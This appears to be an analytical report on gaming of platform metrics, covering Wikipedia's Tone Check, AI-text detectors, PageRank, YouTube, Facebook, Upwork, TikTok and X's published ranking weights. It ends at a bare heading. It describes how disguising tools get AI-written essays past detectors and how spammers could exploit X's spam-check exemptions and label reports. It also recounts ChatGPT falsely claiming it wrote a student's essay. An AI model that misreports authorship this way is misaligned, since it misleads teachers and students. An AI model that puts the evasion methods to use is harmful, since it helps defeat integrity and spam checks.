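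Wikimedia's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks of the test, in September 2025, on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias. Editors finished 66.7% of the edits that drew a warning, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in the control group, so the warnings deterred few people. Editors dismissed at least one warning in 57% of the published edits that drew one. Even so, other editors reverted 5.3% fewer of the edits that drew a warning than of similar control-group edits on desktop, and 19% fewer on mobile.

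When editors revised their text in response to a Tone Check warning, the revert rate was about half that of the control group. Editors who revert an edit judge the text, not the model's score, so changes that fooled only the model should not have lowered the revert rate. But the report covers only 125 published edits with a warning, and the difference could easily be chance. Much of it may also come from who chose to revise, because people who take advice about tone are probably more careful in other ways. Wikimedia has since switched Tone Check on by default on the three Wikipedias.

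Promotional tone is a fairly weak proxy for a bad edit. Editors revert 22% of newcomers' edits that contain typical promotional words and about 15% of those that don't, according to Wikimedia's *Tone Check*. Someone advertising a company could remove the promotional words and still publish the advertisement. An earlier feature, described in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*, prompts inexperienced editors to add a source before they publish. An editor could cite something irrelevant, but finding a real source usually improves the article.

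Warning writers seems to affect them more than hiding their posts without telling them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in which filtering offensive content out of view did not change how people behaved. Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, contrast the Nextdoor results with studies of Facebook and Reddit, in which people broke fewer rules after a platform removed their post. Those platforms had told people about appeals and future penalties, and Grüning and Kamin suggest that removal may work only with this kind of notice.

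### Checking an essay with an AI-text detector

AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Schools and universities use them to look for cheating, and students can often use the same kind of tool before they hand in their work. An honest student whose essay gets a high score has a reason to rewrite it, even if it is good, because the score could lead to an accusation.

*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found that students on Reddit discussed AI detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%), and that they often feared a false accusation that had not happened. One student wrote that a teacher had asked ChatGPT whether it had written an essay, and that ChatGPT had said yes. The study did not measure whether students rewrote their work, and people who post about detectors are probably more anxious than most.

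Recent research shows more about how well rewriting works than about how many people do it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written texts after a tool designed to disguise AI writing had altered them. They also flagged human writing that an AI model had only edited, a use many courses allow. These results depend on one disguising tool, and the researchers could not confirm that the original texts were free of AI or that the light edits changed only the grammar.

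If students who use AI disguise it and honest students do nothing, most accusations can be false. Suppose a language model wrote 100 out of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900. It flags 90 AI essays and 18 honest ones. If the students who used AI all disguise their essays and the detector then catches only 4% of them, it flags 4 AI essays and the same 18 honest ones, so about 82% of the students it flags are innocent.

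Better detectors may not solve this problem. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues mathematically that any useful detector that judges a single text on its own must sometimes accuse honest students, because some people write like a language model. Students writing in a second language may be especially at risk. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) compared false positives on social media posts by autistic and non-autistic writers, and suggests that the real gap may be larger than the one it measured. It adds that a false accusation may be especially distressing for autistic students.

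Honest students who rewrite to avoid a false flag are correcting a mistake, so they are not gaming in Cofone and Strandburg's sense. But their essays may get worse. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that, outside the sciences, texts with more academic vocabulary tended to get higher detector scores. A student who wants a lower score might therefore replace a precise word with a vaguer one. If anxious students check their essays and rewrite them, the honest students who still get flagged will mostly be those who didn't know to check or couldn't pay for a detector.

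### Why detectors give writers more reason to game

Students have much more at stake than people posting comments. A flagged essay can lead to a misconduct case, whereas Twitter users lost nothing by ignoring the prompt, and the worst immediate outcome on OpenWeb was that a comment didn't appear. If higher stakes explain why OpenWeb's commenters revised and disguised their writing more than Twitter's users did, students should do both even more, though no trial has compared these groups directly.

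Students can also retry more often than commenters. OpenWeb and Coral allow one revision before the comment goes to the moderation system. A student with access to a detector can check an essay as many times as the service permits, and the teacher sees only the final version. The main obstacle is that the teacher may use a different detector, which could flag an essay that passed the student's.

The two kinds of score also differ in whether editing can fix what they measure. A toxicity score roughly measures something in the text, so removing an insult usually lowers the score and improves the comment. A detector's score is a guess about who wrote the text. Rewording an AI-written essay can lower that score but can't change where the essay came from, so a student who wants an honest low score has to write a new one themselves.

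## Cases of gaming under public and hidden metrics

Someone who gets a warning about one comment has little reason to study the classifier behind it, but people whose income or audience depends on a metric may study it for years. The table lists five cases in which many people did. The platform made the metric or its aim public in the first three cases and hid how the metric worked in the last two.

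| Case | What people could see | What they could change | What a better result brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's PageRank | A score from 0 to 10 for any web page | Links to their pages | A higher place in search results |
| YouTube's ten-minute minimum | The threshold | The length of a video | Room for more advertisements |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | The aim, but not the weights | The subject and tone of posts | More readers |
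| Upwork's Job Success score | Their score, but not how Upwork calculated it | Their dealings with clients | More work |
| TikTok's moderation | Removed videos and view counts | Their choice of words | Fewer removals and, they hoped, more viewers |

### PageRank and the trade in links

PageRank is Google's rating of how important a web page is, judged by the links that point to it. In the version Google's founders published in 1998, each link passes on part of the linking page's own score:

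score passed on by a link = 0.85 × score of the linking page / number of links on that page

A page with a score of 8 passes on 0.68 through each link if it has ten links, but only 0.068 if it has 100. Site owners who want a higher score therefore need links from high-scoring pages that link to few others. They can buy these links or earn them by publishing something worth linking to, which improves the site.

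Google had promoted PageRank in research papers and press releases from the start, so people knew that links counted before they could see any scores. In 2000 it released a browser toolbar with an optional meter that showed a simplified score from 0 to 10 for the page the user was viewing. According to Search Engine Land's *RIP Google PageRank score*, most toolbar users probably never switched the meter on, but people who worked in search engine optimisation did. They could look up the scores of their own pages and of any page where they might buy a link, which made links much easier to price.

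Networks of sites began selling links. Google lowered the scores of one network, SearchKing, and some of its members, or removed them from its results. SearchKing sued and lost, because the judge ruled that search results were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Other networks took its place. People who didn't want to pay for links left their own in blog comments and forums, so much of the harm fell on site owners who weren't buying or selling links. In 2005 Google backed "nofollow", a tag that stops a link from passing on any score, but link spam continued.

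Google withdrew public PageRank scores slowly, removing them from its tools for site owners in 2009 and apparently last updating them in the toolbar in 2013. The toolbar feed stopped on 15 April 2016 (Schwartz, 2016, *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark*). Google still used a more complex version of PageRank internally, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fully Turns Off Feed To Toolbar PageRank*.

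Search Engine Land blames the visible score for creating the link trade, but this is an experienced observer's opinion, given without a count of links sold or a measure of how search results changed. Google also became the dominant search engine in these years, which would have made links more valuable even without a toolbar. Withdrawing the public scores was not a good test of the claim, because they had already been out of date for more than two years. The same article predicted that the trade would continue because people knew Google still relied on links, and in 2019 Google introduced another tag, this time for paid links. The toolbar probably helped buyers and sellers agree on prices, while the demand came from the effect of links on search rankings.

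### YouTube's ten-minute minimum

YouTube's rule was simpler, and the evidence about it is much better. Creators could put one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and as many as they liked in a longer one. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) argues that most creators did not know this until November 2015. Before then, the option appeared only as a small extra box on YouTube's editing page, and only for videos that had already reached ten minutes. A new tool then displayed the option permanently.

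Kerkhof followed 15,877 German creators whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes, using about 1.35 million videos uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017. If creators were stretching videos to qualify for more advertisements, many videos should have ended just past ten minutes. A cluster of videos at that length appeared only after November 2015, mainly among creators whose videos had been fairly close to ten minutes before.

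For each extra minute in their typical video before the change, creators were 2.9 percentage points more likely to start uploading noticeably more videos of 10 to 14 minutes. A creator who usually made 8-minute videos was therefore about 15 points more likely to do so than one who usually made 3-minute videos. Strategic classification predicts this pattern, because people near a threshold need the least effort to cross it. Creators who filmed cars, animals and sport responded most, while creators of music, comedy and video-game recordings hardly responded, presumably because a song or a joke is hard to lengthen.

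Kerkhof estimated the effect on quality by comparing creators near the threshold with creators further from it, before and after the change. Gaining the option of more advertising breaks reduced the share of positive ratings by about 4 percentage points, from 91%. However, Kerkhof could not tell whether viewers disliked the videos themselves or the extra advertisements.

Views rose, but the estimated increase became smaller and less certain after Kerkhof allowed for trends in each creator's audience. YouTube may also have promoted videos with more advertisements, since it takes a share of the revenue. Besides padding their videos, creators became about 20 percentage points less likely to cover the most popular topics. Kerkhof suggests that they moved into niches where viewers annoyed by advertisements had fewer alternatives. Some viewers may have gained from the wider choice.

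This is the most convincing counterfactual of the five cases. Before November 2015, a creator's distance from the threshold had no clear effect on the topics they chose. A clear effect appeared only after the new tool was introduced. But the tool also made breaks easier to add, because creators could drag them along a timeline and preview them, so the study can't fully separate the effect of knowing about the threshold from the effect of this convenience. The study also leaves out creators who were already making longer videos, some of whom had probably known about the threshold for years.

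Creators gave another reason for making longer videos. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, an executive at a sports video network said the network was trying to increase watch time because it believed YouTube favoured this. That could explain a general increase in video length, but not a cluster of videos just past ten minutes.

YouTube later lowered the threshold to eight minutes, according to the blog of the stock-music company PremiumBeat. This shifted the incentive to stretch videos from nine-minute ones to seven-minute ones. YouTube earns money from the extra advertisements, so it had little reason to treat longer videos as abuse. It has since tried to make ad breaks less annoying by moving them to less disruptive points in a video. Creators can still place breaks by hand, but YouTube warns that they may lose revenue if they do, according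 to EMARKETER's *YouTube adjusts mid roll ads to minimize disruptions*.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would help people interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching and reading. Unlike X, which later published its ranking weights, Facebook did not publish its own. They became known through internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

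The documents set out a points system that Facebook used to measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction (including an angry face) or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Ten people arguing in the comments under a post therefore produced as many points as 300 people liking it. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

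In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race. If all of them had counted as significant, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

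Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works." None of these parties needed to know the weights, because they could see how many reactions each post received and make more of whatever did well.

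Facebook's staff took these accounts seriously, but the accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs negative campaigns has a reason to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017. That period began before Facebook's announcement, and the conflict is an obvious alternative cause.

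Some evidence suggests that the feed got worse. Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the feed's quality had declined. Internal researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. But users found posts shared by close friends more meaningful, and tests in August 2018 indicated that the change had slowed a decline in comments. Such tests provide little evidence of how publishers adapted, because even if Facebook had randomly assigned users to the old or new ranking, publishers would have written the same posts for both groups.

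Nobody knows what publishers would have posted if the ranking had stayed the same. A report by the tracking company NewsWhip, which Nieman Lab covered in 2019, found that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated Facebook a little over a year after the 2018 change. Nieman Lab noted that such content might have risen anyway. Warzel argues in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us* that before 2018 Facebook already encouraged a great deal of mediocre news and entertainment, which people watched passively and which made them feel worse.

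Facebook was slow to undo the change. In April 2019 one of its data scientists proposed limiting posts that had spread far beyond the original author's friends and followers. In the spring of 2020 Facebook stopped ranking civic and health posts higher for being likely to draw comments and shares as they spread, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the fix to other subjects if it reduced engagement. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Its parent company, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would show people more political content again.

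### Upwork's star ratings and its opaque score

Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, tried both public and hidden metrics. The two main studies of the change do not name the platform, but their descriptions fit Upwork. Rahman's *Inside the Invisible Cage* calls it TalentFinder, and *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) calls it a large online labour market. Clients in the market studied in *Reputation Inflation* rated freelancers on skills, quality of work, availability, adherence to schedule, communication and cooperation, the same six criteria listed on an older Upwork help page.

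Clients gave each freelancer up to five stars, and anyone could see the result. The share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To find out whether freelancers had improved or clients had become more generous, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the written comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars in 2006 to 4.86 in 2016, but the rating predicted from the comments rose to only 4.25. About two-thirds of the rise was therefore inflation. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The size of the effect depends on the method, and *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed only 35–45% of the rise to lower standards.

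Freelancers caused some of this inflation. In a survey cited in the 2017 version, 20% of clients said they had felt pressure to leave better public feedback. Other clients probably gave high ratings out of kindness. As high ratings became normal, a four-star rating hurt a freelancer more, so clients became less willing to give one. The scores could lose their meaning in this way even if no freelancer tried to game them.

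For ten months the platform also asked clients for a private rating, which neither freelancers nor other clients could see. Clients were more honest in private. Of those who said they would definitely not hire a freelancer again, 28.4% still gave that person at least four stars in public. In March 2015 the platform began publishing an average of each freelancer's private ratings, updated after every five new ones so that nobody could tell which client gave which rating. The private ratings started to rise immediately. They went up by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale compared with what the clients' written comments predicted, and the gap kept widening.

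The written comments give this study a fairly credible counterfactual, although no group of clients kept the old system. Fear of angry freelancers probably doesn't explain the rise, since the ratings were still anonymous. Filippas and colleagues think clients mainly didn't want to hurt anyone's chances of finding work. They add that freelancers may have begun telling clients how much the private ratings mattered. In either case, publication made the ratings visible and gave them financial consequences at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

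Upwork's new Job Success score was supposed to distinguish between freelancers again. The company announced that it would replace the five-star average on most of its site because the new score had helped top freelancers win more contracts. *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, Gaskell's summary of Rahman's research, reports that far fewer freelancers had top scores after the change. Hiding the calculation seems to have worked in that respect.

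Freelancers no longer understood their scores once the criteria were hidden. Rahman interviewed them and describes the results in *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021). Some people's scores fell after a project in which nothing seemed to have gone wrong. When freelancers thought they had worked out a rule, they couldn't confirm it, because the algorithm had changed or other freelancers' experiences differed. They had no way to appeal. One highly rated freelancer compared the score to a grade based on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

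Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others cut back their activity on the platform. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) found that the response depended on how much people relied on the platform for income and whether their score had fallen. Those who relied on it and had lost points tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, although the platform could suspend them for it. Those who could afford to leave looked for work on other sites. Both responses cost the platform revenue. Rahman's earlier dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), calls the freelancers' behaviour "superstitious reactivity" because they could never check whether anything they did had affected their score.

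This research explains well how people reasoned about a hidden score, but it can't show how many reacted in each way or whether their work got better or worse. Freelancers who lost points may have had weaker records to begin with, and might have looked for work elsewhere under any system.

Upwork has since made the score easier to understand. In December 2023 it gave public feedback more weight so that freelancers could connect their results with their score, according to its *Job Success Score Update* (2023). It no longer asks for private ratings because freelancers and clients found them confusing, according to its *How to view and share your feedback from clients*. Clients can instead leave a private note, which only the freelancer sees and which does not affect the score.

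Public ratings are now the only feedback that counts toward the Job Success score, and clients have inflated such ratings before. If Filippas and colleagues are right about the cause of that inflation, the new scores will gradually become less informative too. The law may also help freelancers. Wang (2026) wrote in November, in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, that new European protections for platform workers were about to take effect, but questioned whether workers and regulators could see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them.

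### Coded words on TikTok

TikTok publishes rules about the subjects it restricts, but users can't inspect the classifiers that enforce them. Many users believe that certain words will get a video removed or shown to fewer people, so they replace those words with substitutes, often called algospeak. "Unalive" stands for killing or suicide, and "seggs" for sex. "Le dollar bean" means lesbian, and comes from how TikTok's text-to-speech voice read "le$bian" aloud.

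Creators can see that TikTok removed a video or that few people watched it, but they usually have to guess whether a word was responsible. If a video with a coded word does well, others may copy the word even if it made no difference, so the habit can spread much like the superstitions of Rahman's freelancers.

Most of the evidence that coded words help comes from what creators themselves report. A better test would be to upload the same video from many similar accounts, half with the ordinary word and half with the coded one, and compare removals and views. Comparing existing videos would be less reliable, because people who use coded words tend to make videos about riskier subjects and may differ in other ways.

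Replacing a word with a code word is gaming if it hides an advertisement for pornography, but not if it only keeps a video from being removed by mistake, as when someone uses "unalive" in a video about preventing suicide. In both cases, viewers who don't know the code word may misunderstand the video, and people who search for the ordinary word may not find it.

A platform can add a coded word to its filters once the word becomes common, but honest users then have to find another. A modern language model could recognise most of these words from context, so they probably protect users less now than they would against a simple list of banned terms. People may keep using them anyway. "Unalive" has spread into everyday speech, so using it in a video no longer shows that the speaker is trying to evade a classifier.

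### Separating visibility from money

People who could see a metric knew exactly what to aim for. Link buyers looked for pages with a high score, and YouTube creators made videos just over ten minutes long. Freelancers and TikTok users also changed their behaviour in response to hidden rules, but in many different ways, and they often couldn't tell whether it had helped. This fits the theory of guessing a hidden rule, in which people still respond to a secret rule, but less accurately.

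The contrast does not prove that secrecy reduces gaming, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, a freelancer can't buy a satisfied client as easily as anyone with money could buy a link. Facebook's case also falls between the groups, since publishers knew what the ranking was meant to do and worked out the rest from their own results. They might have worked it out without any announcement. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that he noticed political videos performing worse in mid-2017, months before Zuckerberg announced the change.

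The YouTube case comes closest to separating the effect of visibility from the effect of money. Longer videos could already earn more before November 2015, but few people knew this, and the videos Kerkhof studied did not cluster past ten minutes until the threshold became prominent. After that, the share of videos between 10 and 14 minutes rose among creators who ran advertisements but not among those who didn't. The chance to earn more had little effect unless creators both knew about it and ran advertisements. The size of the reward also mattered. Creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had more to gain, changed their topics to suit the extra advertising, while smaller creators mostly did not.

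In the other cases, visibility and rewards are harder to separate. Facebook announced its new aim and changed what it rewarded at the same time. The PageRank toolbar showed a score that already affected a website's value, but nobody measured the link trade before and after its release. The reward does not have to be money. Polish parties wanted votes, and many people who use coded words on TikTok earn nothing from their videos but want others to see them.

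The available evidence probably makes public metrics look easier to game than hidden ones. Researchers who know that a threshold is ten minutes can look for a cluster of videos just past it, but they can't do this when the platform keeps the threshold secret. Anyone who works out a hidden rule also has good reason to keep quiet about it. These five cases are well known because people reacted strongly to the metrics. Disclosures that changed little would have attracted much less attention, so the cases can't show how often publishing a metric leads to gaming.

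## X's published ranking weights and label reports

In August 2026, X published the weights behind its For You feed and began testing Under the Hood, a report that shows users the labels X has given their posts and account. X had already released parts of its code several times, including once while it was still called Twitter.

### The 2023 code and the blocking exploit

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. It withheld the data used to train its models, and one critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called any release without that data "completely dishonest." According to CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, the code could double a paying subscriber's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among people who did. Anyone could get this boost by buying a subscription, without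 writing better posts, but Twitter wanted to sell subscriptions and so probably wouldn't have considered this gaming.

The ranking rule also let people harm others. Twitter lowered an account's reputation score when other users unfollowed, muted, blocked or reported it, so a group could agree to do this to someone they disliked. MITRE added the problem to a public catalogue of security flaws on 3 April 2023 as *CVE-2023-29218* (2023). NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, in the US government's vulnerability database, classes the attack as simple to carry out and reports that people used it in March and April 2023. Twitter disputed the entry, saying that letting negative reactions affect ranking was "a conscious design decision."

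These attacks are hard to blame on the release. Twitter published the code on the last day of March, so anyone who attacked an account earlier that month had not read it. People could also guess without the code that mass blocking would hurt an account. X now tells users on a help page that it treats blocks and mutes as signs that people don't want to see an account's posts. The code may have convinced more people that the tactic worked, but neither database entry includes counts of attacks before and after publication.

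The Knight First Amendment Institute thought it was too early to tell whether the release would make gaming easier. It argued that the risk did not in principle justify secrecy, because a platform can look for gaming and make its ranking harder to manipulate. However, that work requires engineers, and Twitter had just let go many of its own.

### Code without weights

In January 2026 X released code for a new system built on a version of Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. A further release on 15 May, described in xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), added a small trained model and a program to run it. Neither release included the ranking weights, so readers could see that X predicted replies and likes, but not whether a reply counted twice or fifty times as much as a like.

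People offered advice anyway, and some of it conflicted. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in January that old tricks such as adding many hashtags or posting at the best time of day would no longer do much. Glitchwire told people seeking an audience to post when their followers were active, keep links out of their main posts and consider paying for a subscription. It acknowledged that X had left out the weights and various thresholds, so much of this advice was guesswork.

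X was already dealing with people who gamed it for money. In July 2026 it removed nearly 4,000 accounts from the programme that pays creators a share of its revenue. These accounts can't have relied on the published weights, which came out a month later.

### What the August weights multiply

On 13 August X published the ranking weights it was using. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists them for a Russian security news site. The headline is misleading, as the article explains, because each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it.

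The table applies four of the weights to a post with invented probabilities. X says that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so the example makes reports that much rarer than likes.

| Predicted action | August weight | Chance that this viewer does it | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
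| Report | −234 | 0.004% | −0.009 |

These four actions give the post a score of about 0.076. Link copying has the largest positive weight. One more percentage point of predicted link copying would add 0.20, as much as 40 more points of predicted liking. But link copying is so rare in this example that a one-point increase would require viewers to become 21 times as likely to copy the link. An author who doubled the chance of just one action would add 0.050 to the score with replies, 0.025 with likes and only 0.010 with copied links.

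*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, explains that X sets the weights partly according to how common each action is. A rare action would barely affect the score without a large weight, which is why the weight for a report is so large. People divided the size of that weight, 234, by the 0.5 for a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On 14 August, X added a note to the code to correct them.

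Collecting reactions is therefore not enough to game the score. If a creator gets 100 friends to copy a link, X does not add 100 times 20 points. The copies help only if they raise the model's predicted chance that other viewers will copy the link too. According to comments in X's code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave in similar ways, so a hundred accounts that exist only to promote each other's posts would probably change the model's predictions for those accounts more than for ordinary readers.

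X counts a user's negative reaction in its ranking only if the post appeared in that user's home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have much less effect than the groups that attacked accounts in 2023. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that mass reports could still influence moderation or the data X uses to train its models.

Authors who want a higher score mostly have to write posts that the model predicts ordinary viewers will react to. These may be better posts or engagement bait, and the weights don't distinguish between them.

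### Rules that are easier to game than the weights

Other rules in the August code depend on things an author can change directly. For example, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 on an original post if the author and the viewer follow each other. A viewer with a 1% chance of replying then adds 0.20 to the score instead of 0.05. X presumably wants to favour posts from friends, but an author can get the higher weight by following any follower back, without improving their posts. Following back a stranger would help less than following back a friend, since strangers are less likely to reply, but an author could follow back thousands of them with almost no effort.

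To help new authors, X can also lift one post to around 15th or 16th place in a viewer's feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. Someone could open many accounts and use the published thresholds to keep them small enough to qualify, which would give them more chances at this place. X's spam systems might catch these accounts.

Publishing the code can also discourage gaming by showing people that a trick works poorly or not at all. When several posts by one author compete for a place in the same feed, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. An author who learns this has less reason to flood the feed. Someone who reads that hashtags don't count in the ranking can stop adding rows of them, which would make their posts easier to read.

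X withheld the prompts for the model that looks for coordinated spam in replies, but it published the rules for when that model runs. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that X skips the check if the original poster has fewer than 1,000 followers or the thread is less than two levels deep. It also discards the result if the model flags only one post, or if the original poster has already replied to the suspected spammer.

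A spammer could use these exemptions without seeing the prompts, for instance by replying only to small accounts. Fewer people would see the spam there, which is the reason X gives in the code for not checking. The exemption for people the author has already answered is more useful to a spammer, who could ask a harmless question first and post the advertisement after getting a reply. This doesn't show that spammers have done so, but it suggests that X withheld the wrong part, or at least too little.

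### Growth advice and tools built on the code

Creators began giving advice on the day of the release. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that a shared link was "worth 40x a like" and that one report could destroy a post. In both claims, Malk treated the weights as if X applied them to counts. X issued a correction a day later, when such posts were already spreading.

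Marketing sites published advice within days. On 17 August, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on a Business Insider guide to working within the system. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advised musicians about video, "reply loops" and penalties for links. But the August weights give a small positive value, 0.2, to the chance that a viewer opens an outside link. A post with a link might still rank poorly if the model predicts that people will react to it less.

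Other people built software, such as *x-algo*, a toolkit based on a reading of the code X released in May. It runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and has a web version with functions for scoring, improving and composing posts. Its advice can't come from X's actual weights, because the May release didn't contain them.

Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, suggested that users give the ranking source code and their own account data to any language model to find out what affects their posts, according to Social Media Today. A user who does this might discover that a label was a mistake, or might get a list of things to change. Coleman also told TechCrunch that X would consider code changes proposed by outsiders, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports.

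The complexity of X's code now offers less protection against gaming. The August release ran to more than 300,000 lines, which few creators could have read themselves, but one person with a language model can now summarise each change for everyone else. Peter Mick, a creator who goes through every release with Claude, posted *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a summary of an early December update that changed 211 files. It covers the new weights, the new exemptions from spam labels and features that X had written but not switched on.

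### Revised weights and labels for engagement bait

X kept changing the weights after it published them. The table compares the August values with those in Mick's summary.

| Predicted action | 13 August | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Send the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
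| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

X changed the weight for "not interested" four times in under four months. The latest change raised the penalty from the week before, and Mick presents it as a larger penalty for posts outside an account's usual topic. But the feed sorts posts by score, so the weights matter only relative to each other. Over the whole period, X raised the weight for a like by 42% and the penalty for "not interested" by only 29%. One "not interested" therefore offset 86 likes in August and 79 in December, if both are equally probable. A copied link went from 40 times the weight of a like to 28 times, so anyone still following the advice from August is using outdated ratios.

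The change most relevant to gaming was a set of labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X added the labels to its code on 19 November without switching them on. In early December it began checking for them on the top 200 candidate posts for each feed. X says that when a post has the reply label, "predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The share and click labels work the same way. Mick thinks X is probably applying the labels already, but the final switch is not in the public code, so nobody outside X can confirm it.

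In the example above, suppose the author adds "Agree or disagree?" and the chance of a reply rises from 1% to 3%. With the August weights, the score rises from 0.076 to 0.176. If X then labels the post as bait and ignores replies, the score falls to 0.026, about a third of the score without the question. Adding the question would raise the post's expected score only if X missed the bait more than a third of the time.

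That makes the label a strong deterrent, and unlike a lower reply weight, it doesn't penalize posts that get replies for other reasons. But it depends on a classifier, which can make mistakes. If the cook asks readers which flour they use and X mistakes the question for bait, honest answers no longer help the recipe's ranking. Authors can also try to prompt replies less openly, such as by leaving an obvious mistake in the post for people to correct.

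X also corrected labels that had penalised ordinary conversation. Some of its spam labels last 30 days and apply to very fast replies, gibberish or replies that look AI-written. Since 24 November X has not applied these labels to users replying to a post that mentions them by name, and in December it extended the exemption to users answering a reply to their own post. A week before that extension, one of X's tests had required that such answers not be exempt. The exemption helps honest users, who often answer quickly when someone writes to them. Spammers can also learn from it that two accounts can avoid these labels by replying to each other.

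The bait labels do not show that the August release caused more bait. Mick mentions a check for posts that ask readers to copy the link, the action that growth advice had singled out. X may have added this check because such posts had become common, or because it expected them to become common. X could also have been planning the labels since before the July removals.

### The Under the Hood reports

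Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool* that X began testing Under the Hood on the same day it published the weights. To qualify for a report, an account must be at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the previous month, according to X's download page as transcribed by Roboin Blog. At first, X offered the report only to a randomly selected group of eligible accounts. By November, it was open to both free and paying users who met the conditions, according to popculturenews.

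The report covers one calendar month and arrives after the month has ended. X generated the developer's July report on 8 August, when a post from 31 July was eight days old and one from 1 July was more than five weeks old. Neither post could have gained much from a correction by then, because a feed mostly shows recent posts, so the report is more useful for deciding what to do next.

In September, X began including restrictions required by local law in the report. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* that users can now see whether X withheld a post in a particular country after a legal demand. This gives users little to game, since rewording a post doesn't usually remove a legal demand. On 30 October, X also began naming individual posts in the report, which it said had been a top request.

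X names the posts that received a given label only if they make up less than 5% of the account's posts that month. The developer, who had posted 383 times, could have up to 19 posts labelled as spam and still be told which ones. Someone who posts ten times a month is eligible for the report, but an account needs at least 21 posts in the month before X will identify even one, because one post in 20 is already 5%. If the cook publishes 12 recipes a month and X labels one as spam, the report won't tell the cook which one.

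Before the change, Roboin Blog guessed that X left out individual posts to prevent abuse. The 5% rule fits that explanation, because an account that posts almost nothing but spam would see only a total. But a spammer could get around the rule by hiding four test messages among 96 harmless posts, then checking which of the four X had labelled. They would have to wait for the next report, but someone with many old accounts could run many tests in the same month. An honest user who posts occasionally has too few posts and accounts to do this.

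Software companies also found a use for the reports. Five days after the launch, *X Under the Hood Checker* (Akdogan, 2026) presented a free tool from Circleboom that explains the labels in a user's file. The page warns, correctly, that the file doesn't cover posts that did badly for other reasons, such as weak early engagement. It then directs users to Circleboom's shadowban test and its tools for removing fake followers, which may appeal to people whose reports show no labels but who still worry about their reach.

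### What outsiders can check

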